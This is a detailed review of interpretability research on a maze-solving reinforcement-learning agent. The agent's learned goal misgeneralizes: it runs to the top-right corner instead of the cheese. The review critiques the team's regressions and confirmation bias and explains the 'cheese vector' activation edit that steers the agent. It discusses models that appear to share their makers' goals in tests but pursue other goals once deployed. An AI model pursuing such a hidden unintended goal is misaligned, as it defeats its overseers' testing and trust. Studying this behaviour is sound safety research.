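# Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking in a maze-solving agent, and what its investigators knew beforehand

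## The maze agent and what was known before anyone looked inside it

In 2023 a small team led by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, studied the internals of a neural network that plays a maze game. The network controls a mouse, and the game gives a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads up and to the right, as if the corner were the goal. Turner's team found numbers inside the network that change with the position of the cheese. They also found one edit to the network's internal computation that makes the mouse ignore the cheese and another that draws it to the corner.

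The team knew about the agent's corner-seeking before they started, because other researchers had trained the network, described the habit in print and put videos of it online. In the team's formal paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) point out that tests of behaviour can mislead, since a model may appear to share its makers' goals and then competently pursue others once it is in use. Looking inside the model might reveal such a goal when behaviour does not. But the team already knew this agent's unintended goal, so finding signs of it inside the network may show that goals leave readable traces, or only that people who know what they want to find will find something that fits. Telling which requires knowing exactly what the team knew and which steps of the work relied on it.

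### The mazes and the training

The game belongs to Procgen, a set of simple video games whose levels a program generates at random. Turner described the maze version in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), which he posted as TurnTrout. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and solid wall pads out the smaller ones. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops or sealed-off areas, so exactly one shortest path joins any two open squares.

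In the original game the cheese can lie anywhere. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the idea of tying the reward to a place, so that an agent might learn the place instead of the reward, came from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in 2019. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) applied this idea by altering the maze generator so that the cheese always lay in the top-right corner. They trained an agent on these mazes by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode, and nothing for anything else.

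They later loosened the rule on where the cheese could lie and trained a series of networks. For the n×n network, the cheese lay on a random open square among the top-right n×n squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues count 15 of these networks, for n from 1 to 15. Each trained on 100,000 generated mazes over 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Turner's team worked mainly on the 5×5 network. The region where its cheese could lie covers all of a 3×3 or 5×5 maze but only one twenty-fifth of a 25×25 maze. Cheese therefore did appear in every part of a maze during training, though only in very small mazes.

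### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent trained to maximize a reward R is run under different conditions and earns little of that reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. A mouse that runs through the maze without a wrong turn to an empty corner fits this definition, but one that gets stuck in dead ends does not, because it has lost its skill at mazes.

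To make "acts capably toward something" exact, they compare two explanations of a path τ that the agent has taken. If the path is the work of a goal-directed agent, its probability is

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) P(R),

where the sum runs over a set of candidate reward functions R. If it is the work of a "device", a policy that nothing has optimized toward a goal, its probability is

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) P(d),

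where the sum runs over possible devices d. A policy misgeneralizes when its test reward is low and the agent explanation gives its paths, on average, the higher probability. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20×20 grid small enough for the sums to be computable. Paths that ran efficiently to the goal's old position came out as an agent's with probability 0.9999. Paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point came out at 0.0674.

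The same method can rank the goals an agent might have, since P(R | τ) is proportional to P(τ | R) P(R), but it ranks only the candidates that someone has listed. In the grid world, the list consisted of every accessible square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and for the mazes they instead watched the agent and named a goal that fitted its behavior. They say that other goals might fit too, and that a plausible one was enough for their purpose.

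The same researchers tested an agent's goal more closely in CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall, so the agent might have learned either "move right" or "go to the wall". When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". They report no comparable test for the maze. Turner's team therefore had "go to the top-right corner" as a reasonable description of what the mouse does, but other descriptions had not been ruled out. For example, the mouse might be going to the far end of the maze, which is also the top right because the mouse starts at the bottom left.

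### How often the networks reached the cheese

When the cheese had always been in the corner square during training, the agent ignored it in test mazes and went to the corner. As the region where the cheese was placed during training grew, the networks reached randomly placed cheese more often, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner is no longer a reliable guide to the cheese when the region is larger. They published the success rates as a curve, without a table of values.

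Mini and colleagues report that the 1×1 and 2×2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. *Maze-solving agents* (Turner, 2023) explains the extreme case: if the cheese never affects where the mouse has to go in training, nothing in training leads the network to take account of it. Turner also noted that even the 15×15 network sometimes goes to the corner.

The 5×5 network reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 test mazes, even though the agent's known fault is running to the corner. Mini and colleagues counted only mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, so cheese that happened to lie on the way to the corner did not inflate the figure. Luck may still have contributed. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of a related game with a yellow line in place of the cheese, notes that even an agent moving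 at random usually hits a goal object before the episode times out, though the mazes in that study had been shrunk to 5×5. Even so, this network ran to the corner in only a minority of the test mazes. The blunt description of the agent as ignoring the cheese fits the network trained with the cheese in one fixed corner.

### The network

The policy network takes a 64×64 pixel colour image of the entire maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. It has no memory, so each decision depends only on the current image.

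The network that turns the picture into a move has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million adjustable parameters in total. A convolutional layer slides the same small window of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The layers form three blocks of five, and each block shrinks the grid. After the third block, the network flattens everything into one long list of numbers, which it uses to compute a probability for each of the mouse's five options: moving in one of four directions or standing still. It also estimates future reward from that list, but only the training algorithm uses that estimate.

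A forward pass is one complete run of the network from picture to output, and an activation is any number the network computes during that run. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every picture. At the layer Turner's team studied, about halfway through the network, the activations (32,768 in total) form 128 grids of 16×16, called channels. Because convolutions keep the spatial arrangement of their input, a position in a channel corresponds roughly to a position in the maze, and one can lay a channel over the maze and compare the two by eye. Information has not travelled far by this layer, so a pixel in the top-left corner of the picture can affect only a 5×5 patch of each channel, and one in the middle only a 10×10 patch.

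The network picks moves at random according to its probabilities, so any single run through a maze depends partly on luck. Ulisse Mini, a member of the team, proposed a drawing that avoids this. The researchers place the mouse on each open square in turn, run a forward pass, and draw an arrow whose horizontal part is P(right) − P(left) and whose vertical part is P(up) − P(down). If the probabilities are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for standing still, the arrow points 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down. The arrows form a vector field that shows where the mouse tends to drift from anywhere in the maze. The field loses some detail because a zero-length arrow can mean either that the mouse will stay put or that it is equally likely to go left and right. The team said these drawings quickly corrected mistaken ideas they had held about the agent's tendencies.

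### From the preprint to the paper

The work came out in pieces over about two and a half years.

- May 2021: Langosco and colleagues post their preprint. David Krueger, who joined them afterwards, proposes the experiment with training regions of different sizes, so the 5×5 network comes later than this.
- 2022: the conference version, by Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), appears in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.
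- January 2023: Turner tries his first idea for an edit, the "cheese vector", and sees it work in a few mazes.
- Around 1 March 2023: with the first phase of experiments finished but unpublished, Turner invites readers to forecast the results.
- 11 March 2023: Turner, Peli Grietzer and colleagues publish the main findings as a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*.
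- 31 March 2023: Turner adds the edit that draws the mouse to the corner.
- 20 April 2023: a statistical study of the mouse's choices follows.
- October 2023: Mini, Grietzer and colleagues gather the results, with some new experiments, in the formal paper.

### Four kinds of prior knowledge

It helps to sort what Turner's team knew into kinds, because different pieces of knowledge matter for different steps of the work. The team did not do this themselves.

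The investigators knew that the cheese was the rewarded object. Without knowing this, they would have had to treat everything in a picture of a maze as a possible target, including the walls, corridors, background colours and mouse. Instead, they could start by comparing pictures with and without the cheese.

The investigators also knew which region of the maze held the cheese during training. They therefore knew where a habit based on location would lead the agent, and they took the name "top-right" from that region for whatever they found there.

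Langosco and colleagues had also described the agent's test behaviour and released videos of it, which Turner watched before he considered any experiments. The team's first ideas about what influences the mouse came from watching such videos too. But Turner avoided the results for the other networks in the series so that he could later test how well he predicted them.

Finally, the investigators had shard theory, which Turner had helped to develop. It holds that a trained agent contains several influences on its decisions, called shards, and that each becomes active in situations like those in which it earned reward. The theory leads one to expect that the mouse has more than one goal, that one can tell from its training history which goal will win in a given maze, and that the goals consist of smaller parts that one can manipulate separately. In the discussion of the March post, Turner wrote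 that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without the theory. He also wrote that "we looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them", which a sceptic could quote as easily as a supporter.

Turner bases the expectation on the training setup as well as the theory. The 1×1 network would get full reward by always going to the corner, so training rewards that behavior as much as going to the cheese. The 5×5 network would not, because a mouse that reaches the right region still has to step on the right square. A 5×5 network that gets nearly full reward in training must therefore respond to the cheese somehow, at least near the corner. This seems right, and anyone who knew the rewarded object and the training region could have worked it out without looking inside the network. It is less clear whether the network therefore has several goals, because a single rule, such as "go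 up and right until the cheese is close, then go to it", would do just as well in training and could be described as either one goal or two.

The team already had all four kinds of knowledge when they picked the network, and they chose it for its known test behaviour. "We chose this network because it exhibits goal misgeneralization", Mini and colleagues write, adding that it was large enough to be hard to understand and that mazes are easy to visualise. The existence of a pull toward the corner is therefore not one of their discoveries. But this was the first network they loaded, so they did not search for one on which their methods happened to work.

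An investigation that begins this way is vulnerable to hindsight bias and confirmation bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out, notice and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The team wrote down forecasts as they went along to guard against hindsight bias. Written forecasts do much less against confirmation bias, because a person can record an expectation in good faith and then read ambiguous evidence as having met it.

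## How the agent's choice between cheese and corner was measured

To find out what leads the mouse to the cheese or to the corner, Mini and colleagues looked for features of a maze that predict its choice. They reason that if such features exist, the network pursues different goals in different situations rather than picking one at random.

### The decision square

In a hypothetical maze, a corridor runs six squares up from the mouse's starting place and then forks. The left branch reaches the cheese after four squares, and the right branch reaches the top-right corner after twenty. The mouse makes the same first six moves whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner, and its path differs only from the fork, which the team call the decision square. If the cheese were in the right branch, on the way to the corner, the maze would have no decision square, because a mouse heading for the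 corner would reach the cheese anyway.

Since the mazes have no loops, the shortest paths between any three squares share exactly one square. The decision square is the one shared by the paths between the start, the cheese and the corner. The game fixes the start and the cheese, but the analysts chose the corner. If they had chosen a different third square, such as the open square farthest from the start, some decision squares would have moved, some would have disappeared, and some mazes without one would have gained one. The definition therefore cannot be used to discover where the mouse goes when it passes up the cheese, because it already includes the corner as the alternative.

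### What the team recorded

For the paper, Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the agent once in each. (A number called a seed determines each maze, so the team refer to mazes by names such as "seed 0" and "seed 22".) They discarded mazes without a decision square. They also discarded mazes with cheese in the training region, the top-right 5×5 squares, because they wanted to see how the agent behaved under new conditions. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs. Always predicting "cheese" would be right equally often, so a useful prediction method has to be more accurate than that.

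The investigators recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the decision square. The other 28.6%, about 1,500 runs, therefore include every mouse that failed to reach the cheese, whether or not it got to the corner. This measure also affects how to interpret the role of distance. Each move is partly random, so a mouse has more chances to go astray on a longer path. Even a mouse with a constant preference for cheese would reach distant cheese less often.

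Peli Grietzer and Turner acknowledged this problem in the April 2023 statistical study, the last of the four posts that TurnTrout (2023) collected in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*. When they edited mazes by hand, they instead looked at the probability that the agent's first step from the decision square would be toward the cheese.

The team tried eleven candidate predictors. Ten were distances, which they got by measuring five pairs of places in two ways: in a straight line, and in steps along the corridors. The pairs were

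- the cheese and the decision square,
- the cheese and the top-right open square,
- the cheese and the training region,
- the decision square and the top-right open square,
- the decision square and the training region.

The eleventh was the straight-line distance from the bottom-left of the game grid to the cheese, a rough proxy for how close the cheese was to the top right.

All ten distances depend on the location of the corner. Eight have the corner or the training region at one end, and the other two start from the decision square, whose position depends on the corner. The list did not include the size of the maze, the number of forks or the direction in which each branch leaves the decision square. The regressions can therefore show that corner-based distances predict the outcome, but not that the corner is a better reference point than some other place.

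### The regressions

The team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors x₁, x₂, … into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

A negative coefficient b means that a larger distance makes reaching the cheese less likely. The team also added a penalty on coefficient size that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. They fitted each model to 80% of the runs and measured its accuracy on the remaining 20%.

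In the March post, Mini and colleagues started with all the candidate predictors, removed them one at a time and kept the four whose removal lowered the accuracy. With those four, the model predicted 83.3% of outcomes correctly, against a baseline of 69.1% in that set of mazes. The paper's model has three predictors and an accuracy of 82.4%, against a baseline of 71.4%, so it avoids a little over a third of the errors that always predicting cheese would produce. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, since the mouse's moves are partly random.

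The strongest predictor in both versions is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right open square. The mouse is less likely to get cheese that is far from this square. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the mouse detours four squares for cheese that lies well along the way to the top right. In the other, it passes by cheese that is only two squares off the route but close to the start.

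A reader of the March post found this effect surprising, because convolutional layers apply the same filter across the whole image. The team replied with heatmaps of how often the mouse found the cheese for each position of the cheese relative to the corner. The mouse always found cheese in the training region, and its success rate fell with distance, though not linearly. The team cautioned that the maps do not show causation. Only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so some of the decline may come from maze size, which none of the regressions included.

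### Correlated distances and flipped signs

Another reader warned that correlation between predictors, which statisticians call multicollinearity, makes regression coefficients unreliable, even in their sign. Suppose two distances are almost equal in every maze. A model that adds five times one distance and subtracts five times the other makes nearly the same predictions as a model that uses neither. Both therefore fit the data almost equally well, and small chance variations in the sample determine which fits better.

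The usual measure of overlap among predictors is the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. Values above 4 count as a warning. Six of the eleven candidates beat the baseline on their own, and the factors among these six ranged from 5.2 to 108. A factor of 108 means that the other five account for about 99% of that predictor's variation.

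To address this, the team looked for coefficients that keep their sign. Each of the six distances has a negative coefficient when it is the only predictor in the model. If the coefficient turns positive when the other distances are added, the team call this a sign flip and take it as a reason not to interpret that predictor. They fitted all six distances together on 2,000 random splits of the data, and three of the coefficients stayed negative in every split.

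| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient among all six | Coefficient among the stable three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Cheese to training region, straight line | 77.5% | +0.282 | not used |
| Cheese to training region, steps | 73.5% | −0.003 | not used |
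| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% | +1.142 | not used |
| Accuracy of the whole model | | 84.1% | 82.4% |

The April study and the paper differ on one number in this table, the coefficient among all six for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The April study gives −0.523 and the paper gives +0.523. The minus sign must be right, because the paper's text lists this distance among those whose sign never flipped.

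The two accounts also differ on a check in which the team refitted the model on 200 random subsets of the predictors. Mini and colleagues write in the paper that the coefficients of the three stable distances never changed sign. Turner, replying to the reader's warning under the March post, reported that this was true of the two distances between the decision square and the cheese, but that the straight-line distance from cheese to corner "had a few sign flips". The flips matter little, because that distance has plenty of other support, but the paper's wording is stronger than Turner's earlier report allows.

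### The predictor the team discarded

The fourth predictor in the March post was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the training region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was far from the corner. The team had expected the opposite. Under shard theory, a mouse far from the corner is in a situation unlike those where it was rewarded for taking cheese, so the cheese should attract it less. They wrote that the result confused them, and later concluded that it was a statistical artifact.

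A reader suggested that the farther away the corner is, the less likely the mouse is to go there, so more runs end at the cheese. The geometry of the mazes gives this some support. If the cheese is k steps from the decision square and the corner is m steps from it, the path from the cheese to the corner is k + m steps long, because in a maze with no loops it has to pass through the decision square. Once a model contains k, adding k + m is equivalent to adding m. The coefficient of +1.142 for the steps from cheese to corner can therefore be read as the reader suggested, with a longer route to the corner favouring the cheese.

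In the April study, adding this distance to the stable three brought the accuracy from 82.4% back to 84.1%, the same as with all six. Grietzer and Turner still declined to interpret it, because its sign had flipped and they saw no intuitive mechanism. But a flip is to be expected if the reader's explanation is right. On its own, the distance k + m mixes a part that works against the cheese with a part that works in its favour, and only a model that also contains k can separate them.

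The reader's explanation is not established either, because the predictors are so strongly correlated. Editing mazes by hand to lengthen only the route to the corner would test it. Still, the team had reason to distrust the positive sign because of their theory. If they had started from the simpler idea that a pull weakens with distance, they would have had reason to keep it.

### The straight-line effect

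Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment before the project began. He wanted to know whether the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters after accounting for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away in a straight line but twenty by the corridor. An agent that only discounts reward by the time needed to collect it should be influenced only by the number of steps. Based on shard theory, Turner thought that cheese that looks close would activate the cheese-seeking influence more strongly, even though the agent sees the whole maze at once.

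The regression gave a negative coefficient, as he had predicted, and Mini and colleagues put the effect in the summary at the top of the March post. But multicollinearity harms the estimate for this distance the most. The distance has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps. Even among the three stable predictors, its variance inflation factor is 4.66, which about doubles the uncertainty in its coefficient. Removing the distance from the three-predictor model lowers the accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, a difference of about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly 1,050.

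Removing the number of steps causes an even smaller drop, 0.5 points, and Grietzer and Turner took this as support for the straight-line effect because they were already sure that the steps matter. However, their confidence about the steps came largely from editing mazes. When they lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn toward it. Edits that change only the straight-line distance are harder to make, and the few they managed gave mixed results.

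They also ran the agent in a second batch of 10,000 mazes, where dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce the model's accuracy. In the April study they rated the evidence for the effect as weak, and Turner said he would no longer have made it a headline result. He also reported in the discussion of the March post that the effect had not appeared in the second batch, and said he did not know why.

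The paper came out six months later. In its main text, Mini and colleagues again present the effect as a finding, writing that the network's pursuit of its goal is "perceptually activated" by cheese that is visually close. In the appendix they are more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps, but they say only that their conclusions held on another dataset of 10,000 mazes. They do not mention that the effect had disappeared in that dataset.

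In the appendix, Mini and colleagues also fitted the three stable predictors to about 550 mazes for each network trained with an n×n cheese region, from n = 3 to n = 15. The coefficients for the number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner were negative in all 13 networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was much less consistent. It was exactly zero for n = 3, 11 and 12, close to zero for n = 10 and 13, and positive for n = 14. With 550 mazes and a penalty that erases small coefficients, a zero does not prove that the effect is absent. Even so, they are generous in a footnote when they call the straight-line finding "mostly consistent" across the networks.

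These figures also do not show how the effect depends on n, because there is only one network for each value of n. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes over 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze game. An agent's preference could change when the researchers repeated the training and changed only the random seed.

The only behavioural effect the team predicted from their theory is thus the least secure of the three they kept. Even if it is real, it is weak evidence for shard theory, because anyone who knew the architecture might have guessed that nearness in the picture would matter. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring positions.

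### Where the mouse stops in seed 0

The team usually illustrates a decision square with the maze they call seed 0. The cheese is on the left, and from a fork near the middle another route leads to the top-right corner. When the mouse passes up the cheese in this maze, it heads for a dead end on the right instead of the corner. Turner shows the vector field, whose arrows converge on this dead end, far below the corner and outside the training region. The mouse also heads for a dead end in seed 22, and in both mazes an edit to the activations can send it on to the corner.

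Mini and colleagues admit in the March post that they overlooked this for a long time. They had expected the agent to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top right, so they "wrote off deviations (like seed 0) as 'exceptions'". Their expectation led them to dismiss evidence they had often seen, since the dead end appeared every time they drew the vector field for seed 0. They noticed the mistake only shortly before they published, and concluded that the agent's goals are richer than those two.

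The team followed the same expectation when choosing pictures for the March post. They say in a footnote that the vector fields shown give a somewhat slanted view, because they picked mazes where the agent competently pursues the cheese and the path to the top-right corner.

The correction did not change the decision square, the distances or the yes-or-no outcome. Mini and colleagues mention only in a footnote that in some mazes the agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. They count a mouse that stops in a dead end the same as one that runs to the corner, and they describe the regression as predicting whether the network "misgeneralizes". A mouse that merely gets stuck does not misgeneralize in Langosco and colleagues' sense, and seed 0 could be either case. The mouse may be pursuing a goal that leads it to this particular place, or it may be trying to go up and right and taking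 a wrong turn. It is hard to say which without a tally of where the mouse ends up in many mazes.

### Several shards or one utility function

Commenting later on the March post, Turner concluded that the 5×5 network had learned several goals, which are active in different situations and do not all maximize reward on their own. His evidence was that the network had learned to head for the training region, although that goal alone would not earn full reward in training. Discussions of goal misgeneralization, by contrast, often assume that a network happens to learn one of several goals that would each earn full reward. Turner took the behaviour to refute very confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects for reward-maximizing goals. Another commenter doubted that anyone held the view in the form Turner attacked.

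The argument works against the claim that the network learned only to "go to the region", but it is weaker against the claim that the network learned a single goal with more than one part. Grietzer and Turner propose a rival account of this second kind in the April study. In it, the agent maximizes a fixed utility function that gives it some value each turn for being near the top right, plus a constant extra amount if it shares a square with the cheese. The agent discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game.

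A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Let v(d) be the value per turn at distance d from the corner, c the extra value per turn at the cheese, and γ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later turn's value. As before, the cheese is k steps from the decision square and the corner is m steps away. Let D be the distance from the cheese to the corner. Leaving aside what the agent collects on the way, going to the cheese and staying there is worth γᵏ(v(D) + c)/(1 − γ), while going to the corner and staying there is worth γᵐv(0)/(1 − γ). The agent prefers the cheese when

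γᵏ(v(D) + c) > γᵐv(0).

The left side grows when the cheese is fewer steps away and when it is closer to the corner, the two effects the team are confident about. The right side shrinks when the corner is farther away, which would explain the positive coefficients the team set aside. An agent with a single fixed utility function could therefore produce most of the pattern in the regressions.

Grietzer and Turner cite straight-line effects as a reason to prefer a description in terms of shards. The rival account does not obviously explain why the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese would matter, but the evidence that it does matter is weak. The effect of the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner is well supported, and it fits the utility function if d is a straight-line distance. Grietzer and Turner were sceptical that such a function would predict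 well in detail and said that it deserved a fair test, but they did not run the comparison.

They also noted that the two accounts could be separated by checking whether the agent reverses its preference partway through a maze. An agent that maximizes one fixed function would not, so if it prefers the cheese at one square, it still prefers the cheese after moving toward it. An agent made of shards might reverse, since each step changes which shard has the strongest influence. The regressions cannot detect a reversal because they use a single decision point per maze. The vector fields could reveal one because they cover the whole maze, and Grietzer and Turner suspected, with low confidence, that the agent is inconsistent in this way. So far, the regressions support only the claim that the outcome depends on where the cheese and the corner are, which both accounts predict.

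### Recording every end point

A measurement that did not assume the corner as a destination would begin by recording where the mouse ends up. A reader of the March post suggested a suitable tool, though for measuring how much an edit changes the agent's behaviour. The forward passes used to compute a vector field already give the probability of every move from every open square. These probabilities completely describe the agent's behaviour in that maze, and they can be arranged in a table P, with a row for the square the mouse is on and a column for the square it moves to. Each row has at most five non-zero entries, so working with the table takes little compute even for the largest mazes.

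If μ₀ is a list with a 1 for the starting square and a 0 for every other square, then

μₜ = μ₀Pᵗ

gives the probability of finding the mouse on each square after t moves. Since the game ends at the cheese, the calculation should treat that square as one the mouse never leaves. With t set to the length of an episode, the result is a map of end points for one maze, without the noise of single runs. In seed 0, the probability that does not end at the cheese should gather in the dead end on the right, and nobody would need to have heard of the corner to see it there.

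With such maps for several thousand mazes, an analyst could compare descriptions of where the mouse goes when it misses the cheese: "the top-right open square", "the open square farthest from the start", and "the place where a mouse gets stuck if it moves up or right whenever it can". The analyst could then place the decision square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the observed end point, and measure the distances again from there.

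## The cheese vector

The regressions relate the mouse's choice to distances in the maze but don't describe how the network computes that choice. Turner's team had started with that computation in January 2023, by changing it and watching what the mouse did. For their first edit, they measured how the cheese changes the network's activations and subtracted that change. Turner got the idea from work on "truth vectors" in language models, which are directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones.

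### Two pictures of one maze

The method needs two images of the same maze with the mouse at its starting place, one with the cheese and one without. Mini and colleagues call two inputs that differ only in a chosen feature a contrast pair, a term they take from Collin Burns and colleagues' work on language models. Mini's team run the network on each image, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the activations for the image without cheese from those for the image with it. They call the resulting list of 32,768 numbers the cheese vector. It is an example of a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour.

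The team then let the network play the maze with the cheese in place. At each step, the network computes its activations up to the chosen layer, the team's code subtracts the cheese vector from them, and the remaining layers turn the altered activations into move probabilities. Each maze has one cheese vector, which the code subtracts wherever the mouse is. The method doesn't change the network's parameters, so it needs no training.

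In the paper's notation, Activ(m, x_cheese, x_agent) stands for the activations when the maze has layout m, the cheese is at x_cheese and the mouse is at x_agent. The symbol ∅ means that there is no cheese, and x_start is the mouse's starting square. The cheese vector is

Activ_cheese(m, x_cheese) = Activ(m, x_cheese, x_start) − Activ(m, ∅, x_start),

and the edited activations are

Activ′(m, x_cheese, x_agent) = Activ(m, x_cheese, x_agent) + α · Activ_cheese(m, x_cheese).

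The coefficient α sets the direction and strength of the edit. The code subtracts the vector when α = −1 and adds it when α = +1. Mini and colleagues looked for better values of α, but the values they tried made no appreciable difference.

The March post illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary network that has only two activations. They are (1, 3) with the cheese in the picture and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Later, the mouse is in the top-right corner, the cheese is still in the picture, and the network computes (0, 0). The edit subtracts the cheese vector, giving (0, 0) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), and the rest of the network runs on the result.

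### Why the edit differs from erasing the cheese

When the mouse is at the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. If A is the set of activations with cheese and B the set without, the vector is A − B, and A − (A − B) = B. But as Mini and colleagues point out, they compute the vector with the mouse at the start and subtract it at other squares too, where the result need not match the activations without cheese. In the two-number example, the network would not necessarily compute (−1, −1) for an image with the mouse in the corner and no cheese.

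The cancellation works at another square s only if

Activ(m, x_cheese, s) − Activ(m, ∅, s) = Activ(m, x_cheese, x_start) − Activ(m, ∅, x_start).

For the edit to match deleting the cheese, the cheese has to make the same difference to the activations when the mouse is at s as when it is at the start. There would be little reason to expect this in a fully connected network, but it is partly true in this convolutional one, because an object in the middle of the image affects at most a 10×10 patch of each 16×16 channel. The cheese vector is zero outside the cheese's patch, so the edit doesn't change the activations there. Inside the cheese's patch, activations that the mouse can't affect from either the start or its current square get exactly the values they would have in a maze without cheese. The edit and the deletion can differ only where the cheese's patch overlaps the mouse's patch at one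 of those two positions.

A channel has 16 positions along each side and the game grid has 25 squares, so each position spans about 1.6 squares. If the mouse is eight squares from the cheese both horizontally and vertically, the two patches are about five positions apart in each direction and share roughly 25 of their 100 positions. If the mouse and cheese are 16 squares apart in either direction, the patches share none. The patches overlap in most mazes, so the edit is usually partly exact deletion and partly approximation.

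Turner was puzzled that adding and subtracting activations did not break the computation in such a nonlinear network, since the edited values might be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Part of the explanation, which the team do not give, is that the cheese vector changes many values to ones that the network would compute for an ordinary maze without cheese.

### The test on 100 mazes

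Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision square in the mazes with seeds 0 to 99, recording the probability that the network gives to the first step toward the cheese. Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, seed 16, where it increased by 0.005.

A probability read directly from the network is not affected by chance, unlike the single runs behind the regressions, and missteps on a long path cannot lower it. The effect is also much too large and regular to be noise.

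The probability of stepping toward the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of anything else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The figures show that the edited mouse still moves through the maze competently. They do not show that the edit adds any attraction to the corner, because at a fork with three branches, a mouse that does not take the cheese branch, turn back or stop has only the corner branch left. They also do not show where the mouse ends up, since the corner branch may lead to the corner or to some place short of it, like the dead end in seed 0.

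### From cheese motivation to local blindness

The team first hypothesized that the vector held a general motivation to get cheese. If so, subtracting it would weaken the mouse's cheese-seeking and adding it would strengthen it. But when they added the vector in the same 100 mazes, the probabilities at the decision square barely changed. Cheese-seeking could have increased considerably, since the unedited mouse passes up the cheese in many mazes.

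If the cheese vector captured a general motivation, it should work in any maze. The team subtracted the cheese vector from seed 0 in seed 3, and it had no effect. A vector from one maze usually failed in another.

They then worried that the mouse might be missing the cheese only because subtracting the vector disrupted the network. As a control, they instead added random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector's entries to the activations. The arrows in the vector field became short and scattered, and the mouse no longer followed a coherent path. A mouse with the cheese vector subtracted still finds its way through the maze, so the two edits have different effects.

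However, the random control may be too easy to pass. The cheese vector is zero at every position the cheese cannot affect, which is at least 156 of the 256 positions in each channel. Random numbers spread over the whole layer would disturb the representation of walls and corridors far from the cheese, which would probably wreck the mouse's path. A real cheese vector from the wrong maze is a fairer comparison because it has the same size and the same kind of structure. The failed transfer from seed 0 to seed 3 is one such comparison, but a lenient one, because seed 3 is a 5×5 maze surrounded by padding and may have solid wall where seed 0 has its cheese.

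Peli Grietzer then proposed a different explanation, that the vector might affect the network's ability to detect cheese at one particular place in the picture. Subtracting it would signal that there is no cheese at that place, and adding it would signal that there definitely is. If the network already detects the cheese well, a stronger signal might change nothing.

Grietzer's hypothesis accounts for the two failures, but he knew about both when he proposed it. It also makes a new prediction, that a cheese vector will work in a different maze if the cheese is in the same place in the image. The team tested this with seed 795, which has a different layout and wall colours from seed 0 but the cheese on the same square. Subtracting seed 0's vector made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795. A general cheese motivation would not explain why the vector works in this maze and fails in seed 3.

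Mini and colleagues report that a vector often transfers to a second maze even if the cheese there is up to two squares from its original position, both horizontally and vertically. Two squares of the game grid are about 1.3 positions in a channel, so this tolerance is close to the layer's spatial resolution. That fits the idea that the vector encodes a place.

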